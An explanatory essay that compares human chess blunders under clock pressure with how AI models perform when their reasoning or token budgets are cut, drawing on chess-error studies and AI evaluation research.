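# What chess errors under time pressure show about AI systems with reduced reasoning budgets

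## Chess clocks, blunders and reasoning budgets

Tournament chess limits how long each player may think, and players make more serious mistakes as that time runs out. Researchers have measured this effect in millions of recorded moves. Developers and evaluators also limit AI systems by capping how much text a system may write while it works on a problem, how many steps it may take, or how many seconds it has to answer. It is much less clear whether AI systems get worse in a similarly regular way as these limits tighten, or work well down to some point and then fail abruptly.

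A company or regulator might try to keep an AI agent's ability below some level by restricting its compute, the amount of calculation it can use on a task. Whoever sets that limit needs to know in advance how the agent will fail. A small mistake in the limit matters little if ability falls steadily as the budget shrinks, but if ability drops suddenly, the same mistake may decide whether the agent can do the task at all.

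In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare testing a model on a small budget to testing a human expert "under severe time pressure". A model that fails such a test may have run out of budget on a problem it could have solved. They want evaluators to test models on both large and small budgets, because large budgets show what well-resourced actors could do with a model and small budgets show what everyone else could do.

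Ordinary users have already lived through a budget cut. On March 4, 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lowered the default reasoning effort of its programming tool Claude Code from high to medium. On high, some users had waited so long for a reply that the program seemed to have frozen. Users said they would rather have the more capable setting, and Anthropic restored it on April 7, calling the change "the wrong tradeoff". (The company traced that spring's complaints to two other faults as well, so the episode can't tell us how much the lower effort cost by itself.)

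### The chess clock

A chess clock has two displays, one for each player, and only one runs at a time. Under *Article 6* of the International Chess Federation (FIDE) rules, a player makes a move and then presses the clock, which stops their own display and starts the opponent's. The time between moving the piece and pressing the clock counts as the player's. When a player's time runs out, their "flag" falls, and they lose if they have not completed the required moves, however good their position. The game is instead a draw if the opponent could not checkmate them by any series of legal moves.

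The time control is the rule that fixes how much thinking time each player has. Chess players also use the phrase for the move they must reach before an allotment of time runs out, as in "she reached the time control at move 40". Many time controls include an increment, a few seconds that the clock adds for every move, so a player who is nearly out of time gets a little back each turn.

FIDE's (2026) regulations for the 2026 World Championship match in Geneva include all the main types of time control. Each player has 120 minutes for the first 40 moves, an average of three minutes a move. Each player then gets 30 minutes for the rest of the game, plus 30 seconds a move from move 41, and keeps any time left over from the first period. If the match is tied after fourteen games, the players play increasingly fast tie-breaks.

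FIDE's *Appendix A. Rapid Chess* classifies games by the starting time plus 60 times the increment per move, assuming a 60-move game. A game is rapid if this total is more than 10 but less than 60 minutes. FIDE's *Glossary of Terms in the Laws of Chess* defines games of 10 minutes or less as blitz and games of 60 minutes or more as standard chess, which most players call classical.

| Stage of the 2026 match | Time for each player | Total over 60 moves | Class |
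|---|---|---|---|
| Main games | 120 min for 40 moves, then 30 min, plus 30 s a move from move 41 | 160 min | Classical |
| First tie-break | 15 min plus 10 s a move | 25 min | Rapid |
| Second tie-break | 10 min plus 5 s a move | 15 min | Rapid |
| Later tie-breaks | 3 min plus 2 s a move | 5 min | Blitz |

These classes are broad, so knowing that a game was "classical" tells you little about how long the players had to think. For a game to count towards standard ratings, FIDE (2023) normally requires at least 120 minutes if either player is rated 2400 or higher, but only 60 if both are below 1800. Since January 2026, FIDE has also let approved major events use 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, which comes to 75 minutes over 60 moves. Much of the research on human error uses games with three minutes a side for the whole game, which is just too fast for an official blitz rating because FIDE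 (2023) requires more than three minutes.

Time trouble means having very little clock time left for the moves still to be made. In the fifth game of the Geneva match, on November 29, the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, twice spent more than 20 minutes on a single move early in the game and landed in time trouble, according to IANS's *World Chess Championship* (2026), a news agency report. Gukesh fought back to equality, then lost with a queen move on move 31, with ten moves, including that one, left to make before the time control. Time trouble may have caused the blunder, but Gukesh had also been under pressure on the board for much of the game, and one game cannot separate the two effects.

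### What counts as a blunder

A blunder is a seriously bad move, and there are two main ways to decide which moves qualify.

The more common measure of chess errors uses a chess engine, a program that searches through sequences of moves and scores each position in pawns. Centipawn loss is how much worse a move is than the engine's best move, in hundredths of a pawn. If the best move would leave the player 0.60 pawns ahead and the move played leaves them 0.90 pawns behind, the centipawn loss is 150. A researcher can average the losses over a game, or count every loss above some threshold as a blunder.

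Counting errors by the drop in an engine's score has the advantage of working for any position, but it mixes the player's mistakes with the peculiarities of the engine's scoring. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) explains this problem well. The score is an estimate, and the engine may rate one move above another even though both lead to the same result. It is then hard to say that a player who chose the lower-rated move made an error. For example, a player who goes from a rook ahead to a knight ahead loses about 200 centipawns but may still win easily.

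Anderson and colleagues used tablebases instead. A tablebase lists every position with only a few pieces on the board and records whether each is a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play. This result is called the position's minimax value. The tablebase's makers work backwards from finished games, such as checkmates, until they have filled in every position. Anderson and colleagues count a move as a blunder if and only if it makes the minimax value worse for the player who moves, for example by turning a forced win into a draw or a draw into a loss.

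The definition is exact but narrow. The study's tablebase covers only positions with at most six pieces, kings included, which rules out openings and crowded middlegames. The definition also excludes positions that are already lost, because no move can make them worse. Even so, about 200 million games from a free internet chess server yielded 24.6 million usable positions, and about a million games between leading tournament players yielded another 880,000. The definition treats all drawing moves as equal, although some are much harder for the opponent to answer than others.

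Tablebases also give a simple measure of how dangerous a position is, called its blunder potential. This is *b*/*n*, where *n* is the number of legal moves and *b* is the number of those that are blunders. If 15 of 20 legal moves throw away a win or a draw, the blunder potential is 0.75, and a player choosing at random would blunder three times in four. Researchers need a measure like this because players who are short of time may also be facing harder positions.

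### Elo ratings

Move-by-move errors are one way to describe the cost of thinking less. Another is playing strength, which chess measures on the Elo scale. Most amateurs have ratings between 1000 and 2000, and only a handful of people have ever been above 2800 at one time. What matters is the difference between two ratings. If one player is rated *D* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

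E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Take a difference of 200 points. Then −D/400 is −0.5, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Over 100 games the stronger player should collect about 76 points. The formula does not say how many of those come from wins and how many from draws.

FIDE takes expected scores from a printed table. *Some comments on the Rating system*, an older page in FIDE's handbook, describes the formula as a close approximation to that table. The two agree at a rating difference of 200 points, but at 400 points the formula gives 0.91 and the table gives 0.92.

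The Elo scale is useful for machines because it can measure how much worse they play with a smaller reasoning budget. If a chess program with one second a move scores 24% against a copy of itself with more time, its rating is about 200 points lower than the copy's.

### How an AI system spends its budget

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and it produces them one after another. Current models usually write out some working before they answer: they try an approach, check it, and perhaps drop it for another. Every token takes computation, so the length of this working is a rough measure of how much deliberation went into an answer. (Only rough, since a model can also spend thousands of tokens going in circles.)

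An AI agent is a model that acts over many steps using tools. In the software and mathematics tasks that McFadyen and colleagues ran, the tools were a command line and the programming language Python. The model writes a command, and software runs it and adds the output to the text the model reads before its next step. This repeats until the model submits an answer or something stops it. An agent can therefore run short of budget within a single step or over the whole task, much as a chess player can rush one move or mismanage time over the whole game.

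A reasoning budget limits how much reasoning a system may do before answering. There are four common ways to cut this budget, and they differ more than they appear to.

Hard truncation stops a model's reasoning at a fixed number of tokens, whether or not it has finished. If it hasn't, the experimenter can make the model answer from what it has so far or mark the missing answer as wrong. The same model with the same limit can get quite different scores under these two rules.

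With a lower effort setting, the model tends to reason less, but its reasoning is not cut off. Anthropic describes this as gaining speed and saving money "while accepting some reduction in capability". Its Claude models offer levels from low to max, and it recommends low and medium for routine tasks. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, no level guarantees that the model will reason before every reply, and even at the highest levels it may skip reasoning when it only has to process a tool's output. In a related feature called "adaptive thinking" (Fortune, 2026), the model decides how much reasoning a task needs, without a fixed budget. An experimenter who lowers the effort can therefore find out only afterwards how many fewer tokens the model used.

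A cap on total tokens or steps covers the agent's whole run. McFadyen and colleagues set token caps ranging from 5 million for a set of expert-level exam questions to 100 million for a simulated attack on a computer network. Their count includes the text the model reads as well as the text it writes, so an agent with a long history uses more tokens on each further step. Under a cap on steps, a trivial command and a long calculation each count as one.

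A wall-clock deadline is the closest of the four to a chess clock because it is the only one measured in seconds. How much a model can think in a minute depends on the hardware, how busy the servers are and how quickly the tools respond. McFadyen and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared their budgets with those of two published programming tests, which set limits in minutes or turns. They had to estimate from their own runs how many tokens an agent would have used by those limits. They also gave each model call a 90-minute timeout and repeated any run that hit it, so that a slow call never counted as the model's failure. A chess player who runs out of time gets no second chance but can check the clock during the game, while an AI agent often has no equivalent way to see how much time is left.

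### Three tests of predictability

The claim that a system "degrades predictably" could mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

A system passes the test of direction if its performance only stays level or falls as its reasoning budget shrinks. Systems can fail this test. McFadyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer runs made performance worse. They also limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per call because accuracy on their exam questions reportedly peaks there. If it does, cutting a larger budget back to 16,000 tokens would improve the model's performance, even if the cut was meant to weaken it.

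Whether the decline looks gradual or abrupt depends partly on how the results are graphed. Suppose an agent solves each of a hundred tasks if it has enough tokens and fails otherwise. If the tasks require different numbers of tokens, the average success rate falls gradually as the budget shrinks, even though each task goes abruptly from success to failure. Someone who looks only at the average will be surprised by a sudden failure on the one task they care about. The scale of the horizontal axis also matters. Researchers often plot budgets so that each equal step is a tenfold change. If success falls by five percentage points with every step, the graph is a straight line, but the fall from 10 million tokens to 1 million is spread over 9 million tokens, while the next is spread over only 900,000. On an ordinary axis, the curve gets steeper as the budget nears zero, much as human chess errors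 rise fastest when the remaining time nears zero.

The forecast test is the most demanding, and it matters most to anyone who sets limits in advance. A curve passes if it was fitted on some data and predicts other data, whether those are from untried budgets, new tasks or a different model. Even an abrupt failure can be predictable. A chess player loses on time suddenly, but anyone who can see the clock knows to the second when it will happen. A smooth curve may still produce a bad forecast if the next model has a different curve. McFadyen and colleagues ask evaluators to report success as a function of compute, instead of the single score most now publish, which would at least supply the curves to fit. But they also found that newer models usually get further than older ones when the budget is large, so a curve fitted on last year's model may predict this year's poorly.

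## Four views on whether the chess curves carry over to AI

No single source seems to make the whole argument from human blunders under time pressure in chess to AI agents with small reasoning budgets. The four views below combine claims from separate literatures on chess psychology, chess programs and language models, so someone could accept one part of a view without accepting the rest. The views differ on what, if anything, we can learn about a machine from the human time-error curve, which plots a player's error rate against the time left on the clock.

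### Small loss

If skill is mostly fast recognition, cutting the reasoning budget should hurt performance only a little. Good moves come to mind when a strong player looks at a position, because the player has seen thousands of similar patterns. Calculating ahead then mostly checks and refines the first impression.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, defended this account with the results of Garry Kasparov, then world champion. When he played half a dozen grandmasters at once and had little time to look ahead, he performed only slightly below his usual rating. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, found that results in five-minute games accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' ratings. The psychologist Gary Klein holds a broader version of the account, that in many fields the first option experienced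 people consider is usually workable. Vidulich and Tsang (2026) summarize and dispute his view in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*.

Recognition theorists such as Gobet accept that players make worse moves when they have less time. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet asks how much worse. He was replying to the psychologists Chabris and Hearst, who had compared the same grandmasters in slow and fast games. The players had less than a sixth of the time per move in the fast games, but their blunders rose by only 36.5%, from 5.02 to 6.85 per thousand moves. Gobet argues that blunders should have risen more if the players relied mainly on calculation.

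That inference depends on how strongly calculation reduces blunders. If each halving of thinking time raises the blunder rate by the same percentage, Gobet's figures imply roughly 13% more blunders per halving, since a sixfold cut is only about two and a half halvings. A player who relied only on calculation might have a similar curve. Gobet also concedes that nobody can call the increase large or small without a quantitative prediction, or at least a figure for how often weaker players blunder.

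Some chess programs use something close to recognition: a neural network that scores moves without searching ahead. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes one trained on positions from 10 million human games. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, had estimated the winning chances of every legal move in each position. The network plays the move it scores highest, and it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It can play without searching only because Stockfish did so much searching beforehand, taking the equivalent of about 8,864 days of computing to produce the estimates.

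Language models can skip their thinking too. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) does this by giving the model a ready-made line in which the thinking is already over. It reports that, on a single attempt, models generally did better without thinking when tokens were scarce and worse when tokens were plentiful. *AdaptThink* (2025) likewise found that thinking brought notable gains only on challenging problems.

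Tests at different effort settings are perhaps the best evidence that current models lose little performance when they reason less. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at five levels of effort. Between the highest level and the lowest, the model's output fell 91%, from 143.7 million tokens to 13.1 million, but its score on the firm's general index fell only 12%, from 66 to 58.

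The same kind of cut can look much worse on another test. In July, Artificial Analysis had found that the effort levels of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, spanned 407 Elo points on professional work tasks, over a roughly eightfold range of tokens. If those points work as they do in chess, the weakest level would score about 9% against the strongest. Ruoss and colleagues found something similar in Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with search. The network that proposes its moves was rated 2292 when it played alone, and the full engine was rated 2858. That gap implies that the network would score fewer than four points in a hundred games against the full engine, although it would still beat most people. Whether the loss counts as small therefore depends a good deal on the opponent.

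### Gradual loss

The gradual view is mainly about whether the loss can be read off a curve, and less about how large the loss is. The UK AI Security Institute researchers hold the part of this view that concerns measurement. McFadyen and colleagues compared a tight budget to time pressure on a human expert when discussing how to test models, but they did not claim that humans and machines share a curve.

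Their method does show what "reading ability off a curve" means in practice. They run each agent several times on a large budget and note how many tokens it had used when it first earned its best score. For tasks that are simply right or wrong, the success rate at a budget of *t* tokens is then

S(*t*) = (number of runs that had succeeded by *t* tokens) / (total number of runs)

Say there are five runs. Four succeed, after 1, 2, 6 and 9 million tokens, and the fifth never does. The success rate is 80% at 10 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 20% at 1.5 million. The evaluator can calculate the rate for every smaller budget without running the agent again, which matters when a single run can use tens of millions of tokens.

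A curve built this way cannot show that a longer run made the answer worse, because a run that has succeeded stays a success and so S(*t*) never falls as *t* grows. McFadyen and colleagues checked this by counting only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback, and success rates fell on most of their tests. The method also assumes that an agent with 5 million tokens would do exactly what it did in the first half of a 10-million-token run. An agent that knew about the smaller limit might take a shortcut and do better than the curve implies, or rush and do worse.

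The gradual view is consistent with much of the evidence for small losses. Going from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million is about three and a half doublings, so Fable 5.1 gained an average of 2.3 index points per doubling. But an average based on two endpoints doesn't show whether the gains were steady. The gain per doubling probably wasn't constant, because moving from the second-highest setting to the highest added only one point.

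The view also allows different curves for different tests. On some of the Institute's tests, success levelled off early, and on others it was still climbing at the largest budget. But the view does require each curve to be regular enough to forecast results at budgets nobody has tried.

### Collapse

In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) give the main evidence that unfinished reasoning can be worse than none. They let four models solve mathematics problems freely, then limited the models to a fraction of the tokens they had used. With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 17% of answers right, compared with 53% when told to answer without reasoning.

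Su and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because a model stopped midway is left with premises it has set up but not used. Take a counting problem with three cases. A model that has worked out two of them when its tokens run out may add those two and report the total, which will be wrong if the third case isn't empty. If it had answered immediately, it might have guessed correctly from similar problems. They suggest that training on long, complete chains of reasoning may make a model dependent on finishing them.

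If this view is right, the curve has a dip. The model performs tolerably with no reasoning, gets worse when it has enough tokens to start reasoning but not to finish, and recovers once it can finish. A company that halves such a model's budget might do better to switch reasoning off altogether.

A typical chess engine searches one move ahead, then two, then three, and keeps the best move from the last depth it completed. It therefore usually has a usable move whenever it is stopped, and that move tends to improve with more time. Computer scientists call this kind of procedure an anytime algorithm. A language model stopped halfway through a derivation may have no comparable answer to give.

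Language models don't always fail this way, however. In the same experiment, xAI's Grok 4.1 still got 80–90% of answers right with 30% of its usual tokens. Su and colleagues don't know why, and they tested only mathematics, where one missing step can make the answer wrong.

### No transfer

The human curve comes from players who can see the clock, feel the pressure and have been rationing time since the opening, and a token cap reproduces none of these conditions. A player's error with thirty seconds left, for example, may result from a decision to spend twenty minutes on move 14.

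Vidulich and Tsang supply the evidence on human players. In eleven world championship matches, players averaged more than six minutes a move on moves 11 to 20, but less than two minutes on the last five moves before the time control. From move 21 on, moves made in under a minute generally had a lower average blunder score than slower ones, except in those last five moves, where the score for quick moves jumped. The champions were good at choosing which moves to play quickly, but blundered more when the clock forced them to play quickly.

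The players chose when to give up much of their thinking time, so the human curve doesn't clearly show what happens when someone else takes that time away. A fixed token cap applies to easy and hard problems alike unless the model rations its own tokens.

The evidence on AI comes from *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026). Pairs of AI agents negotiating a job contract reached a deal 4% of the time when they knew only the total time allowed, and 32% when they could also see how much remained. The same model almost always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns. It could evidently negotiate, and much of its difficulty with time limits came from tracking time poorly.

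The no-transfer view is open to two objections. First, a developer can show a model a clock, so part of the difference between the two cases may be easy to remove. Second, different causes can produce similar curves. Any system that faces a mix of easy and hard problems will tend to fail the hard ones first as its budget shrinks, whether or not it feels stress. But if similar curves arise so easily, finding one is weak evidence that humans and machines fail for the same reason. The view is easier to defend if it claims only that the numbers from chess don't transfer. Even if both curves bend, an engineer can't use the point at which human players start to blunder to set a token limit.

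### What each view predicts

| View | Human players | Chess engines | Language models | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loss | Experts lose little, and less than novices | The network alone plays nearly as well as the full engine | Low effort scores close to high effort | Large losses among the best players, or on demanding tasks |
| Gradual loss | Errors rise steadily as time shrinks | Each halving of search costs some rating points | Average success falls smoothly | A sudden drop in the average, or failed forecasts for new budgets |
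| Collapse | A player interrupted in mid-calculation does worse than one who moves at once | Little trouble, since the engine always holds a move | A dip where reasoning starts but cannot finish | Unfinished reasoning that beats no reasoning across most models and tasks |
| No transfer | Errors depend on the visible clock, nerves and earlier time use | Losses depend on search alone | The curve shifts with what the model knows of its budget | A human curve that correctly predicts a model's errors in advance |

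### The cruxes

The four views disagree on five points: the shape of the curve, the cause of the errors, what ability remains without deliberation, how the reasoning budget is reduced, and whether the system has information about the reduction.

The human evidence doesn't show a smooth decline as time runs short. Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?*, a magazine report on the study by Anderson and colleagues, said time pressure had basically no effect until players had less than ten seconds for a move. A model whose performance held steady until its reasoning budget was tiny and then dropped sharply would resemble those players more than a model that got a little worse with each cut. An abrupt drop is therefore not enough to show that an AI system fails differently from people.

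The analogy depends on why players blunder under time pressure. If they blunder because they have calculated less, a model with fewer tokens is in a comparable position. But they may also blunder because they are nervous, or because the positions that use up their time are the difficult ones. The more these other causes contribute, the less anyone can infer about compute from the human curve.

Performance without deliberation depends on the task as well as the system. When Su and colleagues told four models to answer a hard mathematics contest without reasoning, and set no token limit, three got between 3% and 10% right. The fourth, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, got 50%. Models do far better on grade-school mathematics. The small-loss view could easily be right about a model's routine work but badly wrong about the hardest tenth of its work, which may be the part a regulator cares about.

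Some of the apparent conflict between findings of small losses and findings of collapse may come from how researchers reduced the reasoning. Artificial Analysis lowered the effort setting, which lets a model finish its reasoning, while Su and colleagues cut the reasoning short. Both results could be correct, even for the same model. A fair test would run one model on the same tasks with each method, keep the average number of tokens equal, and compare the scores.

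A model that is told its token limit could avoid the dip. With 2,000 tokens left, it could answer directly instead of starting a derivation that needs 10,000. It is unclear whether current models would use this information well, since Sehgal and colleagues found that instructing agents to keep track of time themselves helped some models and hurt others.

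## How human errors rise as the chess clock runs down

For most of a fast game, the time left on the clock has little to do with how often players blunder. Anderson and colleagues found this in three-minute online games, in positions with six pieces or fewer. They grouped moves by how many seconds the player had left when starting to think, and calculated the share of moves in each group that threw away a win or a draw. This share was nearly flat above roughly ten seconds and rose sharply below that.

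The ten seconds are all the time a player has left for the rest of the game. Pacific Standard's report described them as the time for a single move, but that would be slow in a three-minute game, where a player who makes 40 moves has an average of 4.5 seconds for each. A player with 15 seconds left and ten moves to play has only 1.5 seconds per move, but is still in the range where the error rate is flat.

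The curve has the same shape at every rating, but the blunder rates converge as time runs out. With ten seconds left, they range from about 5% for the best players to 7.5% for the weakest. As the clock nears zero, they are all close to 11%, so the best players' rate more than doubles while the weakest players' rate rises by about half. This counts against the small-loss view, according to which skill should protect people who have no time to calculate. It doesn't refute that view, because these players were amateurs rated roughly 1200 to 1800, and recognition theorists are mostly talking about masters.

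The curve also leaves out losses on time. A player who runs out of time makes no move, so the loss doesn't count toward the blunder rate.

### Whole games

Positions with six pieces are a small part of chess, and their simplicity may partly explain the long flat stretch. In *Hunting for Context in 336 Million Blitz Moves*, a Chess.com post, Jordi_Agost looked at complete three-minute games and counted any move that lost at least 100 centipawns as a blunder. In these games, errors rose with more time left on the clock. Players in every rating band got sharply worse below 30 seconds and worse again below 10.

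Players rated 2000–2099 blundered on 12.0% of moves with more than a minute left and on 22.7% in the last ten seconds. For players rated 800–899, the rate rose from 21.4% with more than two minutes left to 32.4% in the last ten seconds. Both rates rose by about 11 percentage points, which is a much larger proportional increase for the stronger players. The stronger players still blundered less often in the last ten seconds, so these figures do not show the near-tie that Anderson and colleagues saw. One reason may be that the figure for the last ten seconds combines moves made with nine seconds left and moves made with one. Another is that a crowded board gives a stronger player more chances to do better than a weaker one.

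These figures probably overstate the effect of the clock. Players make their first ten moves with plenty of time, often from memory, and across all ratings only 6.6% of those moves were blunders. The "more than a minute left" group includes many of these moves, while the "last ten seconds" group has hardly any. Some of the increase from 12.0% to 22.7% therefore comes from the stage of the game rather than time pressure.

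### How dangerous the position is

Anderson and colleagues could handle this problem better because they could compare positions with similar blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders. Blunder potential mattered more than the time left. Players rated 1500–1599 blundered less often with 8 to 12 seconds left than with over a minute left in positions where blunder potential was 0.2 higher. A higher rating did not make up for the difference either. Players rated 1200 with 5 to 8 seconds left and a blunder potential of 0.4 did better than players rated 1800 with 42 to 58 seconds left and a blunder potential of 0.8.

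A simple formula captures how the blunder rate depends on danger. Imagine a player who picks moves at random, but is *c* times as likely to pick any particular sound move as any particular blunder. Give each of the *b* blunders a weight of 1 and each of the *n* − *b* sound moves a weight of *c*. The chance of a blunder is then

*b* / (*c*(*n* − *b*) + *b*)

Dividing top and bottom by *n*, and writing β for the blunder potential *b*/*n*, gives

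β / (*c* − (*c* − 1)β)

The best-fitting value of *c* is about 15 for the online amateurs and about 100 for the leading tournament players. In a position where half the legal moves are blunders (β = 0.5), the amateur's chance of a blunder is 0.5 / (15 − 7) = 0.0625, or about 6%. The leading player's is 0.5 / (100 − 49.5), or about 1%.

Anderson and colleagues fitted one value of *c* to each set of games, so the formula doesn't include the time left on the clock. Still, one way to picture time pressure is as something that lowers *c*. The last column below shows what would happen if time pressure halved the amateurs' value.

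| Blunder potential | Leading players (*c* = 100) | Amateurs (*c* = 15) | Amateurs with *c* halved to 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.8% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 37.5% | 54.5% |

Halving *c* roughly doubles the blunder rate in safe and middling positions, but raises it by less than 50% in the most dangerous ones, where the rate is already high. The measured curves similarly keep roughly the same shape while the blunder rate rises about tenfold from the safest positions to the most dangerous, and they are somewhat shallower at the dangerous end. The agreement is only qualitative, and the halving is an invented figure, but the similarity suggests that time pressure multiplies the risk already in the position.

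*Nonlinear amplification of human decision errors under time pressure and positional ambiguity*, a preprint on 39,922 blitz positions from seven elite players, ranks time pressure as the dominant factor in its model's predictions, whereas Anderson and colleagues found that danger outweighs time. The ranking can easily depend on how well a study measures each factor, and the preprint uses an engine's evaluations where Anderson and colleagues used the share of losing moves. Seven elite players are also a narrow group. In both studies, risk is highest when a player is short of time in a difficult position. In the preprint, though, the combination adds a multiplier of only about 5.1% in the most extreme time range, at an evaluation difference of 300 centipawns.

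### A model that sees the clock and one that does not

Some chess programs learn from millions of human games to predict the move a person of a given rating would make, including mistakes. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) asked whether such a program needs the time left on the clock as an input. They also measured how human errors vary with the time left.

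The researchers grouped positions by how much of the starting time the player had left. With more than half of it left, people lost an average of 60 centipawns a move. With less than 5% left, they lost 136. A few lost queens can raise these averages as much as a great many small mistakes. In a three-minute game, 5% is nine seconds, close to where the curve for endgames bends. But the games ranged from bullet, which is faster than blitz, to rapid, and in a ten-minute game 5% is 30 seconds.

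The same study shows when players start to hurry.

| Share of starting time left | Average time spent on the move |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | 4.5 seconds |
| 20–50% | 4.5 seconds |
| 5–20% | 2.4 seconds |
| Less than 5% | 1.2 seconds |

On average, players did not speed up between the top row and the next. This may partly explain why the endgame curve stays flat for so long, because players lose little thinking time per move until the clock is too low to keep their earlier pace. If so, a curve plotted against time remaining partly reflects how players ration their time.

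Dziwniel and Lu trained two models with the same design on the same data. The time-conditioned model received the time control, both players' remaining time and the time spent on each of the last eight moves (counting both sides). The time-blind model received zeros instead. They tested both models on games from May 2026, several months after the last game in the training data.

The time-blind model had to learn a single style of play, however much time was left. It played slightly worse than people who had plenty of time and better than people who had almost none. In the last 5% of the clock, it lost 14.9 fewer centipawns per move than the humans. The time-conditioned model came within 1.4 centipawns of the human figure, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

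That comparison doesn't show whether the model was responding to the clock or to features of the board that tend to occur when time is low. Dziwniel and Lu therefore took positions in which the human had been in time trouble and changed only the time information given to the model. The blunder rates with less than 5% of the time left were as follows.

| Who chose the move | Blunder rate on the same positions |
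|---|---|
| The human players | 11.6% |
| Time-conditioned model, told the real clock | 11.4% |
| Time-blind model | 9.5% |
| Time-conditioned model, told there was plenty of time | 9.0% |

Telling the model that it had plenty of time took its blunder rate from 11.4% to 9.0%. The board was identical, so the difference must come from the time inputs. In another sample, the model's blunder rate rose by degrees as Dziwniel and Lu turned the clock down, from 5.2% with a full clock to 8.8% with 2% of the time left. (The 11.6% looks much like the 11% that Anderson and colleagues found near zero, but one comes from engine scores and the other from a tablebase, so the match means little.)

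A heading in the paper describes the blunders in these positions as "clock-caused", which is fair for the model but doesn't follow for people. Two players might reach the same position, one with two minutes left because the game has gone to plan, and the other with five seconds left because they have been confused for the last ten moves. If confused players blunder more however much time they have, a model trained on such games will learn to connect low clocks with blunders. Given a high clock as input, it will then predict what the first player would do, not what the second player would have done with two more minutes. Finding that out would require giving or taking away time at random. Dziwniel and Lu say that their results describe fitted models "rather than human behavior itself".

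Even when told it had plenty of time, the model blundered on 9.0% of the time-trouble positions, compared with 5.2% with a full clock in the broader sample. The comparison is rough because the two samples differ, but players who are short of time also seem to face harder positions, and the positions seem to account for at least as much of the extra risk as the clock does.

### World championship games

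Vidulich and Tsang studied title matches played by seven world champions at a slow time control. Each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves and then another 60 minutes for every further 16. They measured error as the average number of pawns lost per move, as estimated by a chess engine, and counted every loss, however small.

Errors rose steadily from move 21 to move 40, while players spent less and less time on each move. The players then received an extra hour on the clock. Over the next five moves, they played much more slowly and their errors dropped markedly.

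The drop in errors at move 41 suggests that fatigue alone did not cause the earlier rise, since tired players should have kept making more errors. Some of the drop may be a selection effect, because a player who blunders badly on move 38 may resign before move 41, leaving that game out of the later data.

Vidulich and Tsang also looked separately at moves that took less than a minute. Champions played 15% of their moves this quickly between moves 21 and 25, and 34% between moves 36 and 40. These quick moves were much worse when the player had five minutes or less until the time control than when they had more. Five minutes is a lot of time in blitz, so the point at which players get into trouble depends on how many moves they still have to make and how much thought they are used to giving each one, rather than on a fixed number of seconds.

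As a share of the starting time, the two figures are closer. Five minutes out of 150 is about 3%, and ten seconds out of three minutes is about 6%. Vidulich and Tsang picked the five-minute line in advance, because players with ample time averaged about six minutes a move at their slowest. They did not find a bend there, and the champions' errors had been climbing since move 21. The figures therefore don't show that players in every format start to go wrong in the last twentieth of their time.

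### Is it a late collapse?

Errors rise only late in the endgame curve, but in the championship curve they rise over the whole second half of the run-up to move 40. Part of this difference comes from the horizontal axes. Vidulich and Tsang plotted errors by move number, and a player who uses most of the 150 minutes by move 25 will play many moves short of time. Anderson and colleagues plotted errors by seconds remaining, which compresses a dozen hurried final moves into a thin strip at the edge of the graph. A logarithmic axis can straighten some curves that bend like this, but not theirs, because the blunder rate hardly changes as the clock falls sixfold from 60 seconds to 10, and then rises sharply.

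The word "collapse" is harder to justify, because about 89% of the moves in these endgames kept the win or the draw even with the clock close to zero. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 failed far more often when Su and colleagues cut its reasoning short.

But small increases in the blunder rate add up over a game. If a player blunders on 5% of moves and each move is independent of the others, the chance of playing ten moves without a blunder is 0.95^10, or about 60%. At a blunder rate of 11%, the chance is about 31%. Players in time trouble can therefore have very poor results even though most of their moves are sound. An AI agent that needs dozens of correct steps in a row could likewise fail often even if it gets most steps right.

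The human curves all pass the test of direction, at least on average, because errors never fall over any long stretch as the clock runs down. The pattern is different for time spent on a single move, where slow moves are worse on average than quick ones. None of the curves has the dip that the collapse view predicts for language models, where a little deliberation is worse than none. But they are badly suited to finding one, since chess players usually decide when to stop thinking and are rarely forced to move halfway through a calculation.

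### Forecasts

The curve predicts some things better than others, and it does very well for averages over many moves on the same website. Dziwniel and Lu's time-conditioned model had not been trained on any games from 2026, but on those games it still came within 0.2 percentage points of the human blunder rate in time trouble.

A player's remaining time barely helps predict whether a single move will be a blunder. Anderson and colleagues built a test set in which exactly half the moves were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A simple classifier given only the player's remaining time was right 53% of the time. With the two players' ratings it was right 55% of the time, and with the blunder potential, 73%. The full description of the position's difficulty raised this to 75%, and adding the remaining time brought no further improvement. Time was also a weak predictor when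 difficulty was held constant. Within 25 positions that recurred often, a classifier using the players' times was right 54% of the time.

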